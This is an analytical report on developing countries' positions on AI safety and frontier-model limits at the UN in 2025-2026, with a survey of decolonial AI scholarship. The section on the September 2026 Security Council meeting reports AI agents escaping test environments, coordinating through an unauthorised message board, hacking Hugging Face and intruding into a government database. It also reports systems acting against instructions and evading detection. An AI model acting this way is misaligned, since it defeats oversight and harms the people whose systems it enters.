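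In the same speech he complained that "non-market practices and market denial" were undermining the Global South's right to industrialise. Diplomats often use "non-market practices" to mean China's subsidies and state-backed overproduction, so he was probably criticising Beijing as well as the West. India and China both want fewer barriers to technology, but India also wants protection from Chinese industry.

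India has consistently opposed restrictions on access to technology. George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, told the Security Council that governments should avoid the "stigmatisation of technologies" and must not restrict access for development. Parvathaneni spoke more sharply to the Council on 24 November 2026, attacking "technology denial" and the use of technology for "strategic one-upmanship through export control and licensing regimes", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). India's complaint about "technology denial" dates back to the export restrictions that followed its 1974 nuclear test. "Licensing" here most likely means export licences, not government permits to train or release a model.

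Parvathaneni also told the Council that the risks of AI "are real, and we must address them without any hesitation", and he named misuse by terrorists as a grave concern. Two months earlier, at a maritime security event he co-chaired with the Greek foreign minister, Jaishankar said that AI could help attackers find weaknesses in ships, communication networks and undersea infrastructure, according to Republic World's *EAM Jaishankar Highlights AI Risks, Maritime Security at UN*. Indian officials seem to discuss AI's dangers in detail mainly at meetings about security. In the General Assembly, where each government chooses its own emphasis, Jaishankar stressed opportunity and national choice.

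India also presents itself as a provider of help. Parvathaneni (2025), in *Briefing on "Towards a Network for Inclusive AI Capacity Development"*, offered the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, one of the country's leading technical universities, as part of a UN-supported network of training centres. He said that the AI divide would close if the UN could bring "compute, data, skills, and safety" to every country. Listing safety alongside computing power suggests that he sees it as something poor countries lack and want, more than as a restriction.

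At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, said that AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse. The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse* reports that he also said "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps" before the Global South could take a meaningful part in governance. He did not address how this order would affect frontier safety. Capacity gaps take many years to close, and an agreement delayed until then would come after the systems it was meant to control.

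### The New Delhi summit declaration

Hosting the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 gave India the chance to set an international agenda. It was the first of the global AI summits to take place in the Global South. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, Singh traces how the series changed. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, concentrated on existential risks from frontier systems. By the New Delhi summit, the main subjects were AI's spread, adoption and contribution to development.

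The summit's declaration is non-binding and is not a UN document. Press reports give different numbers of signatories because governments kept joining. At first, 88 countries and international organisations adopted it, including the United States and China, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised the total to 91 by 24 February. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the official text, which lists 92 signatories: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund.

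That list includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, but not Pakistan, Nigeria, South Africa or Uruguay, which chairs the G77. Only about 40 of the group's more than 130 members are on it, and they make up less than half of the list. A government may be missing because it objected, because it did not attend, or because nobody in the capital dealt with the request. The declaration therefore can't be treated as the view of the Global South.

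In two short paragraphs on "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". They also mention a shared online collection of safety tools and benchmarks. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, which does not mention frontier models, dangerous capabilities, testing before release or loss of control.

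India chose the summit's theme but did not control the declaration's wording alone. The United States would hardly have signed a text that strictly limited American companies, so it may be as responsible as India for the weak safety section. The declaration is also hard to reconcile with the G77's statement three months later that voluntary approaches are insufficient. India and dozens of other G77 members endorsed both texts. They may see no contradiction, since the G77 sentence was mostly about bias and exclusion, but their support for both shows how little either text commits a government to.

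The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* describes a separate set of promises that companies made at the summit, called the "Frontier AI Impact Commitments". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Indian developers promised to improve how they measure the economic use of AI and how they test their systems in different languages and cultures. Despite the name, the commitments do not deal with frontier risk, but they could help users whose languages the leading companies have neglected.

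In September the BRICS group of emerging economies also adopted a "New Delhi Declaration", separate from the first. It called for wider access to AI and for cooperation on safety and on "mitigating potential risks", according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026).

### Does the agenda serve incumbents?

Critics of the safety agenda often suggest that it serves the countries and companies already ahead. The full argument has three premises: the leaders write the rules, the costs of compliance or the limits on access fall hardest on latecomers, and the gains go to the leaders. The conclusion is that the rules lack legitimacy, or that governments should change them. No government or organisation discussed here makes the whole argument. The table shows which parts they assert and which parts others have to add.

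| Step | What the statements assert | What others supply |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders write the rules | G77 and South Centre: the leaders must not decide alone | That they already do so for safety rules in particular |
| Costs or access limits fall hardest on latecomers | G77: many states may lack the capacity to implement standards. India: export controls deny technology | That safety tests cost small developers proportionally more |
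| Gains go to the leaders | G77: AI capabilities are concentrated. India: states use export controls for strategic advantage | That safety limits add to the leaders' gains |
| The rules lack legitimacy or should change | South Centre: only an equal voice makes governance discussions legitimate | That existing safety limits should therefore go |

**Leaders write the rules.** The statements mostly present this as a warning. In July the G77 said that AI governance "cannot succeed if it is shaped only by" those with the greatest technological capabilities, and the South Centre said that a handful of large economies could not decide it alone. Neither listed rules that the leaders have written. The G77 was rather pleased with the UN's arrangements and praised the Global Dialogue as a universal platform. The premise is more convincing for rules made elsewhere, such as a company's decision about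 who may use its best model, or a US or EU law that foreign developers must follow to reach customers there.

**Costs and access limits fall hardest on latecomers.** India objects directly to export controls, which stop buyers from obtaining chips at all. The cost of meeting standards is a separate burden. The G77's remark on 13 May comes closest to raising it, but the group was concerned with states that lack the capacity to implement standards and did not mention the costs a small AI company might face. The claim that safety tests keep new competitors out of the market is one that commentators have added.

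The usual reply to the Group of 77 and India is that rules can be limited to models above a certain scale. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training on that scale costs millions of dollars, so the extra duties fall mainly on the leading developers. A start-up in Nairobi that adapts an existing model to advise farmers would need far less computation.

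Applying rules only to models above a training-compute threshold addresses much of the worry about compliance costs, but not all of it. Jaishankar claimed a right for countries to develop their own models, and a country trying to catch up with the leaders would eventually cross the threshold too. A fixed threshold also covers more developers each year as computing gets cheaper. Nor does a threshold help countries that cannot buy the chips they need for training.

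**Gains go to the leaders.** The G77 has good grounds for saying that AI capabilities are concentrated, and in July it cited the Scientific Panel's preliminary report as evidence. But the argument holds only if safety rules worsen or protect that inequality, and neither the G77 nor the South Centre says that they do. India makes a similar claim about export controls when it accuses states of seeking strategic advantage. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, came closest to making one about safety limits when he warned against gatekeeping, but he was talking about what might happen later.

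The claim that the rules lack legitimacy needs different support from the claim that they should change. If a few countries wrote a rule that binds everyone, the others can call it illegitimate even if it does them no harm and benefits nobody in particular. The remedy is to give them a say in making the rules. To show that the content of a rule should change, a critic has to show that it does harm, which means proving the claims about its harms and benefits. The South Centre argues for legitimacy through an equal voice, and the G77 said in May that excluding most of the world's population was not "acceptable". Neither inferred that safety standards should be weaker.

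The other main reply is that harm from frontier systems crosses borders. If a model made in California or Hangzhou helps someone release a pathogen, a country's freedom to set its own AI policy will not protect its people. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, told the Assembly in September that national legislation alone could not regulate a technology that crossed every border, according to IANS. In the same speech, he warned that poorly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on "rules designed elsewhere".

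Briceño's two points are compatible, and together they show that the reply is a strong argument against exemptions from safety rules in the name of policy space, because an exempt developer could endanger its neighbours. The reply does not answer the objection about representation, and if anything it supports the critics. A country that would suffer from an accident in a foreign laboratory has a better claim to a say in that laboratory's safety rules than it would if the damage stayed within the laboratory's own country.

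## Do developing states reject catastrophic risk or only its priority?

Hardly any developing states have told the UN that catastrophic risk from AI is imaginary, but few have mentioned it at all. In the Security Council's AI debates of September 2025 and September 2026, and in the General Assembly's general debate of September 2026, leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America mostly asked for rules and a role in writing them. The United States dismissed the danger most bluntly.

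These speeches are easy to misread because a leader who asks for "rules" may mean anything from privacy law to a ceiling on the most capable models. It helps to ask whether the speaker names loss of control or mass harm, and whether they accept limits on frontier systems and on what conditions.

### How many speeches mentioned AI

In the 2026 general debate, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Other counts are slightly lower. The Turkish outlet Anews reports that a spokesperson for the Assembly's president gave a preliminary figure of "more than 60%" of speakers, and that a separate analysis counted 122 countries that mentioned AI.

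The figures are closer than they look, since 128 of 194 is 66 per cent. The spokesperson's number was provisional. The separate analysis counted countries, while the 194 statements must include at least one from outside the UN's 193 member states. The two counts may also have used different rules about what to include. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) notes that President Donald Trump spoke of "super intelligence", which a simple search for "artificial intelligence" would miss.

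None of the counts measures concern about catastrophe, because a sentence about slow internet connections counts as much as a warning about extinction. Nearly three-quarters of the speakers brought up climate change, so AI had not replaced older subjects.

### The Council debate of September 2025

South Korea held an open debate on AI on 24 September 2025, while it was president of the UN Security Council. Yoshua Bengio warned that AI could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a transcript made with speech-recognition software. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, also spoke of AI escaping human control. Most speakers from developing countries described other dangers.

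President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia, who spoke next, warned of autonomous weapons, disinformation and interference in fragile peace processes. He asked for global standards for the responsible use of AI, regular monitoring of new threats and ways to hold people accountable for misuse. He said all member states would have to help write the standards, which would have to suit different contexts. He also warned of "digital colonialism", meaning outsiders' control of the technology and data that African communities depend on. His standards were mainly about how peacekeepers and security forces use AI and would not restrict what companies may build.

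Two other African ministers spoke more bitterly, according to the UN press summary of the debate, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. He refused to let the continent become a "lab rat" for testing new technologies. Musa Timothy Kabba of Sierra Leone recalled what slavery and gunpowder had done to Africans and wanted a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power".

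Kabba demanded limits as protection against the leaders, which is nearly the opposite of the objection that leaders use limits as a gatekeeping tool. Attaf's complaint also fits well with safety testing, since someone who fears that foreign companies will try out unsafe products on Africans has good reason to want tests before release.

Panama's foreign minister asked for an international regulatory framework that would cover the development of AI as well as its deployment, and so apply to the companies that build models. Aidarous al-Zubaidi of Yemen came closest to naming mass harm when he said that if terrorists obtained the technology, it might lead to an escalation that nobody could control.

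Somalia, Sierra Leone and Panama asked for common rules in the debate, but the United States, the leading AI power, refused. Its representative rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI governance. He also said that "ideological fixations" on social equity, climate catastrophe and "so-called 'existential risks'" endanger progress. Critics who object to the priority given to catastrophic risk see it as competing with inequality for attention, but the United States dismissed both concerns in the same sentence.

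### The Council meeting of September 2026

A year later, the Council had actual incidents to discuss. As the Assembly opened, the UN's Scientific Panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents had escaped its test environments in July, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On the day of the Council meeting, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The intrusion happened in June and the agent reached non-public files, according to the Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Neither incident was close to a catastrophe, but they made it harder to call loss of control purely speculative.

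France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Security Council meeting on 23 September. The Council had discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but this was its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems. To justify bringing the subject to a body responsible for peace and security, France argued that AI makes expertise in computing, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, for harmful as well as peaceful ends. Before the meeting, an unnamed European diplomat asked whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day trigger a war, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*.

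The four guest speakers were Bengio and the heads or founders of three companies. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detail on their proposals. Bengio said some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for warning governments and critical infrastructure operators of new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to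 assess frontier systems themselves.

Altman made the critics' objection about representation himself when he said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", though he did not offer any particular government a say. A country with no AI company of its own would benefit from Amodei's proposed evaluation systems and Altman's proposed warning channels only if it had people able to use them, so these proposals depend on capacity-building.

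Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave critics of safety restrictions a useful example. His company had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because the restrictions on comparable American tools got in the way. A hospital or power company in a poor country might have the same problem, with fewer engineers to find a way round it. But attackers can use a less restricted model too, so the case supports better access for defenders more than it supports removing the safeguards.

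Britain and France asked for more control over AI. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, France's Barrot said AI's capabilities had to develop in step with people's ability to understand and control the risks, and he urged states to write common rules within the UN. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain's Ed Miliband called for rigorous testing and for governments to be able to see inside AI companies. He said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency and work towards a single set of global principles and standards. Most developing countries have no seat of their own in the G20, although the African Union is a member.

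The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, raised that problem in the same meeting. She said developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had not adequately helped to shape, as The Straits Times reports. She objected to who shaped the standards, but did not say that they were too strict or that the dangers were exaggerated.

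Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed global governance, arguing that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand." He asked the Council and similar bodies to share best practices instead, which would help countries build their own expertise. That would meet part of the request for capacity-building but would give nobody a say in how American companies develop their models. He also said the rapid progress of frontier AI was no reason to pause it. Russia's deputy ambassador accepted the need for human control of AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation and emergency response.

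Trump had told the Assembly a day earlier that the United States led China in AI by a lot, that "we're going to keep it that way", and that he would encourage the technology, not rein it in. In his account, the United States keeps its lead by refusing the kind of limits that several developing countries want.

### Pakistan's conditions

Pakistan has made the most developed argument of any government outside the leading AI powers, in three speeches to the Council over fourteen months. In the first, during the September 2025 debate, Defence Minister Khawaja Muhammad Asif said that the UN Charter and international law should "fully govern the development and use" of AI, and that states should prohibit applications without meaningful human control, as Dawn reports. Pakistan therefore accepts that some uses of AI are too dangerous to allow. Asif also wanted AI governance to rest on the UN's legitimacy,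 according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability*. His examples were largely military, but he also named disinformation, offensive cyber operations and new kinds of armaments.

In September 2026 Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned that the pacing of frontier models must not become gatekeeping. Jahangir and Hendrix write in their introduction that Pakistan "backed" the calls for pacing, but by their own account Dar said only that Pakistan took them seriously, and a government that does so could still vote against them.

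Dar objects to a few setting the pace while restrictions on access hold the others back, and the prediction that existing divides would grow depends on both conditions. If the leading companies agreed to train nothing more capable than their present models, the countries behind them could keep advancing towards that level, and the gap would tend to shrink. But if those countries could not buy the chips they needed or use existing models, they would stay where they were and the leaders would keep their advantage.

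Dar's demands for human control over AI's pace and for continued access still conflict when it comes to the most powerful models. If the leaders stop at a certain level because anything beyond it is too dangerous, the same limit has to apply to everyone who gets there later. Dar's argument entitles latecomers to approach that limit but not to pass it, and he did not say whether Pakistan would accept it for its own developers. Below the limit, the two demands conflict much less. Pakistan's national AI policy aims to train a million AI professionals by 2030 and create 1,000 local AI products, according to Dawn. Neither goal requires a model more powerful than those now on the market.

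Pakistan's ambassador Syed Haider Shah broadened the condition in November 2026. He said that measures taken in the name of technological security must not become tools for blocking other countries' access to technology and infrastructure, according to a Turkish report, *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. In the same speech he asserted every state's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and asked for safeguards, regulation and human control at every stage from design to use. Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reports that he also said decisions on nuclear weapons must remain in human hands.

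Shah's wording fits export controls at least as well as safety tests, and "must not turn into" is again a warning about the future. The claim to peaceful use resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and kept a right to civilian nuclear technology. Pakistan never joined that treaty and has long experience of being refused nuclear supplies. A similar bargain would be harder to arrange for AI, because a model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen.

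Pakistan is close to China. Dar signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan backs inclusive AI Governance* (2026). But Pakistan appears to be doing more than repeating Beijing's complaints. Fu attacked exclusive groups and pressure to choose sides, and Dar applied a similar complaint to a safety measure, which Fu did not do. A better reason for caution about Pakistan's support for pacing is that Pakistan would give up very little, since it has no frontier AI company to slow down.

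### Speeches in the Assembly

In the 2026 general debate, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye said that a common international legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention. This was one of the most ambitious legal proposals of the debate. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding, but a convention would bind the states that ratified it. Türkiye is not a member of the Group of 77, so the group's joint statements are not made on its behalf.

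President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil criticized the companies more harshly, accusing a handful of them of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" while bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He called failure to take up the regulation of big technology companies and AI an "unforgivable historical omission". His objection to the race gives him some reason to welcome a slower one, but he did not endorse one in the passages that Xinhua reports.

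Mia Mottley of Barbados assumed there would be rules when she asked for every state to have a chance to shape them. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, wanted Africa to have a stake in rules for the "development and deployment" of AI. By including development, he accepted in principle that governments may regulate how companies build models as well as how customers use them.

Other leaders focused on access. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the Congolese prime minister, said, "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide." Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh, used almost the same image and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. John Briceño of Belize raised both development and security, warning that poorly governed AI could "expose critical systems" as well as displace workers.

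Nigeria sounded most like a government that rejects the danger. Vice-President Kashim Shettima delivered his line about "paranoia" on behalf of President Bola Tinubu, so it was a prepared statement of the government's position. But he also said that people could use AI "to wage war". The speech is a strong objection to giving catastrophic risk priority. Shettima was impatient with fear as a guide to policy, but he did not say whether Nigeria would oppose, for example, testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons.

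The table sets the speeches against the three questions, using the passages that the UN and the press have reported.

| State | Loss of control or mass harm | Limits that the speaker accepts | Condition or main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 2025–26 | Uncontrolled AI; nuclear miscalculation | Bans on some uses; perhaps a slower pace for frontier AI | Shared decisions and continued access |
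| Somalia, 2025 | Misuse in conflicts | Global standards for use | All states take part |
| Sierra Leone, 2025 | Not named; fears concentrated power | A framework that restrains the leaders | Protection for everyone else |
| Panama, 2025 | Not named | Regulation of development and deployment | Equal access |
| Türkiye, 2026 | Not named | A UN convention | Faster negotiations |
| Brazil, 2026 | Not named; condemns an unethical race | Regulation of technology companies | Companies must not bypass the UN |
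| Barbados, 2026 | Not named | Rules in general | Every state can shape them |
| South Africa, 2026 | Not named | Rules on development and deployment | An African stake in the rules |
| DR Congo, 2026 | Not named | Standards in general | Participation in writing them |
| Bangladesh, 2026 | Not named | None stated | Technology transfer and affordable access |
| Nigeria, 2026 | War | None stated | Development not held back by fear |

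Most of these governments accept some kind of regulation, but only Pakistan addresses the pace of frontier development. Barbados and South Africa want rules and a share in writing them, but this is not evidence that they support or oppose a pause.

A leader's silence on catastrophic risk is weak evidence that they reject it. The Assembly asks speakers to keep to fifteen minutes, and a prime minister may have to cover a war, a debt crisis and a hurricane in that time. Most leaders also read from prepared texts, so Mohamud's failure to answer Bengio on loss of control does not mean that he disagreed with him. Journalists then choose the sentences they find striking, and they are more likely to report the word "paranoia" than a request for technical assistance.

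The Council's 2025 debate was open to non-members and ran to a third sitting, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, so the speakers discussed here are a small share of those who took part. The 2026 meeting was a briefing, where normally only the fifteen Council members and their guests speak. Most developing countries therefore had no chance to take a position when the Council finally discussed loss of control at length.

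### Argentina's free-market objection

President Javier Milei of Argentina also opposes controls, but his reasons have little in common with those of the other developing countries. He offered light regulation, limited liability and tax incentives.

Milei's complaint that regulators gain power over what others can create resembles the gatekeeping objection, except that the gatekeeper is the government rather than the leading companies. Kabba and Lula wanted public authorities to restrain powerful companies, but Milei wants them to leave those companies alone. Giving Argentina a seat in a standards body would not satisfy him if he thought the standards should not exist. Lower taxes and limited liability would also benefit foreign incumbents that invested in Argentina.

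Milei is therefore closer to Trump than to Dar. His speech shows that a developing country may oppose safety rules because its government distrusts regulation, without any complaint about exclusion. It gives little indication of whether he thinks a catastrophe is possible, since someone can believe that AI is dangerous and still expect regulators to make matters worse.

### The Finnish-Norwegian appeal

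On 21 September 2026, the day before the general debate opened, Finland and Norway sought support for their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The Call proposed specific limits, such as testing before release, and suggested exploring an international institution. It is a better test of attitudes to frontier limits than most speeches because leaders who supported it accepted particular measures, not only the idea of rules.

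The Norwegian government's figure of 22 initial supporters does not show how many came from developing countries, and Jahangir and Hendrix do not name them. Even if all 22 led Group of 77 countries, they would have represented only about a sixth of the group, so the appeal clearly did not begin with the backing of most developing countries. Those that did not join had not necessarily rejected it. Some might not have received an invitation or might have wanted more time. Barbados, Brazil, India and Kenya were willing to sign texts with rich countries, since they joined the European Union, Canada and Australia in a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform, though it was not specifically about AI.

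Neither Finland nor Norway has a leading frontier developer, so it is hard to present their appeal as an attempt to protect a national champion. France, which wants to compete at the frontier, shares some of the critics' complaints. President Emmanuel Macron told the Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that countries needed the capacity to audit models instead of depending on "a handful of private actors". Support for safety limits and resentment of the leading companies are also both common in Europe.

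An international institution could give developing countries a say over the limits, but only if membership were open to them and they had the experts to take part. The appeal's reported terms contain nothing about access to chips, models or training. A government that shares Dar's concerns could therefore agree to every test on the list and still refuse to sign until the sponsors said what its universities and companies would be allowed to buy.

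## Scholarship on decolonial AI and data colonialism

In September 2025, President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia warned the Security Council of "digital colonialism", a phrase that scholars and activists had used for years. Since the late 2010s, researchers have argued that AI companies and the data industry continue power relations that date from the European empires. Their work explains in detail several complaints that speakers at the UN have only a few minutes to make. Most of it is about harms that people already suffer, but its central papers do not argue that catastrophic risk is imaginary.

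### Four accounts of AI and colonialism

The media scholars Couldry and Mejias (2018) set out the best-known version of the theory of data colonialism in *Data colonialism*. They argue that, just as colonisers took land, labour and minerals, companies now appropriate human life itself by recording what people do and using the records as raw material. For example, a phone that logs someone's walk to work turns the walk into something a company can sell. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes the theory's description of the result as "an emerging social order".

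Couldry and Mejias (2022) share other critics' objection to companies extracting value from people's data, but say their own contribution is to place the practice within the centuries-old relationship between colonialism and capitalism. Their theory treats human life in general as the resource being extracted, so it covers a phone user in Chicago as well as one in Accra. This makes it an awkward basis for a claim by poor countries against rich ones.

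Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) base *Decolonial AI* on the concept of "coloniality", the patterns of power that remain after colonial rule ends. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. They distinguish three kinds of harm.

Algorithmic oppression means that automated systems keep one social group below another. Examples include recruitment software that discriminates against women and police systems that learn from records of discriminatory policing. Algorithmic exploitation means that the industry takes unfair advantage of people, often ones already marginalised. For instance, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain.

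Algorithmic dispossession occurs when regulatory policies concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority. Mohamed and colleagues cite the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on data flows, because they did not see their interests reflected in it. The researchers also worry that countries that write guidelines early gain an advantage when others adopt them. This is the closest the paper comes to the gatekeeping objection, but the rules it discusses are about data and ethics, and none of its examples of dispossession is a safety test for powerful models.

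In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that technology monopolies have taken the role of colonial governments, but gain control by selling AI as a solution to social problems instead of using state power and force. In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa and presented the project as humanitarian. Birhane also argues that imported products hold back local ones and leave the continent dependent on foreign software. She rejects this business model but not AI itself, and praises a Kenyan team's system for spotting disease in cassava plants.

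In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) examines the institutions that govern AI. She describes a "paradox of participation", in which an organisation invites more people from the Global South without redistributing money or decision-making power. Inclusion is therefore only a first step, and she wants people harmed by AI, including those who label its training data, to help define the harms and write the rules.

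### One lending app

Lending apps in Kenya show where these accounts differ. Birhane describes two prominent ones, Branch and Tala, which were headquartered in California. App lenders use phone data such as browsing history and location to judge whether someone will repay. Suppose such a company also trains its model on its Kenyan borrowers' records, and a market trader in Kisumu applies for a loan to buy vegetables.

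Couldry and Mejias argue that when a woman in Kenya uses a lending app, the wrong begins when the app turns her daily life into data, even if she then gets a fair loan. Mohamed and colleagues' categories lead to three separate questions: whether the model scores her lower because earlier lenders excluded women like her, whether the company chose Kenya because it could test practices there that were illegal at home, and whether the rules on data and trade keep the model, and the power to change it, abroad.

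Birhane would look at the borrower's debt, where the profits go, and the local borrowing customs that the lending app displaces. Png would ask whether borrowers had any part in setting the rules. She wouldn't be satisfied with a Kenyan official's place on a standards committee if the official couldn't change anything.

Changing the facts makes the differences clearer. The table gives the likely result under each theory.

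| Change to the app | Couldry and Mejias | Mohamed and colleagues | Birhane | Png |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It scores every group equally well | Objection stands | Oppression ends, but exploitation and dispossession may continue | Objection stands | Objection stands |
| A Kenyan company buys it | Objection stands | Dispossession is less severe | Weaker, though the debts remain | Stands if borrowers have no say |
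| It stops collecting phone data | Objection largely falls away | Bias in repayment records may continue | Debt and foreign profits remain | Stands if borrowers have no say |
| Borrowers help write the lending rules | Stands while collection continues | Depends on the rules | Weaker if the rules limit debt | Objection largely falls away |

The theories also apply differently to data labelling, in which workers, many of them in poor countries, tag images or text to train models. Mohamed and colleagues treat this work as a central case of exploitation because it is very badly paid and poorly protected, though they accept that it also brings income and flexibility. Data colonialism fits labelling less well. The company pays for a task, however badly, so the arrangement looks more like ordinary low-wage employment than the capture of someone's life as data.

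### Whether catastrophic risk is a distraction

One can believe both that AI companies exploit Kenyan borrowers and that a future model could help someone start a pandemic. A critic who calls concern about the pandemic a distraction must also show that it takes time, money or political will away from the borrowers. Critics sometimes add that this concern gives companies a flattering way to talk about their products.

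Before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, *Nature*'s editors argued that talk of a future AI doomsday was a distraction and urged people to stop it "when AI poses risks today". They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" were not constructive. Their argument does not rest on colonial history in the passages quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He answered that concern about neglecting other dangers is a reason to manage risks together, not to drop one of them. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender have also argued that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from what companies do now. Some of their examples, such as the exploitation of workers, also appear in decolonial writing.

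The four works above do not go that far. Mohamed and colleagues make a mild version of the priority objection. They criticise the Asilomar principles of 2017, an early set of AI guidelines, for concentrating on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks). They call both subjects "critical issues", but say the guidelines overlooked the unequal spread of benefits and risks, and the fact that people in the conflict zones of developing countries feel threats to peace first.

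Png lists "runaway AI" among the harms that the Northern debate has identified and writes that the Southern debate "expands these concerns" to trade, infrastructure and labour. Her wording adds topics without removing any, but she does not discuss runaway AI further, so it would be wrong to count her as a supporter of frontier limits. Birhane complains about a different distraction, enthusiasm for the latest AI tools, which she writes buried the few warnings about harm at a 2019 technology conference in Tangier.

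Two other arguments are easy to confuse with the distraction claim. The first concerns the word "safety". *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) objects to using it only for human extinction, since biased policing is also a safety issue for the people it affects. The same paper warns that problems of controlling AI could cause serious harm within a decade. The second is the representation objection, which leaves open whether the danger is real. *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, by the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, reports that a series of civil society meetings concluded that corporate and governmental interests from the Global North had captured the AI summits from Bletchley to Paris.

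### African researchers who include catastrophic risk

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), a group of more than twenty researchers and practitioners, argue that AI safety is Africa's concern too. They count "potentially catastrophic" long-term risks as part of AI safety and propose an African AI safety institute. They found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8 per cent of the states measured. They also use the language of colonialism, describing the activities of both the United States and China in Africa as something of a "digital land grab".

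They share some of the worry about attention, warning that a focus on the technical side of safety may lead governments to overlook AI's social and economic effects, but they respond by broadening what counts as AI safety. Most of their examples are disinformation, fraud, surveillance and lost jobs, and their passage on "loss of control" is mainly about armed groups hijacking military technology. The paper is therefore good evidence that African experts want a place in the safety debate, but weaker evidence that they worry about AI escaping human control. Cecil Abungu, a co-author, had addressed advanced AI more directly in a 2024 paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*.

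In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements by ten African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. Development was a high priority in every strategy. When governments discussed safety, they mostly focused on privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They said little about concentration of power or the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems.

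The two authors think this is a mistake. They argue that a few states or companies could use advanced AI to gain unprecedented power, that such systems might pursue aims that conflict with human welfare, and that no African parliament could deal with either problem alone. They accept that poor governments have reason to put hospitals and schools first. But dependence on foreign technology is already growing, so a country that waits until it is richer could end up with rules that others wrote.

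They also nearly reverse the distraction claim, arguing that technology companies influence what governments prioritise and that incentives to adopt AI help push safety off the agenda. Their reading of speeches can't prove this, because it shows what governments emphasised but not why. They thank attendees at a conference of effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted work on catastrophic AI risk, so their interest in the subject did not develop in isolation from Northern debates.

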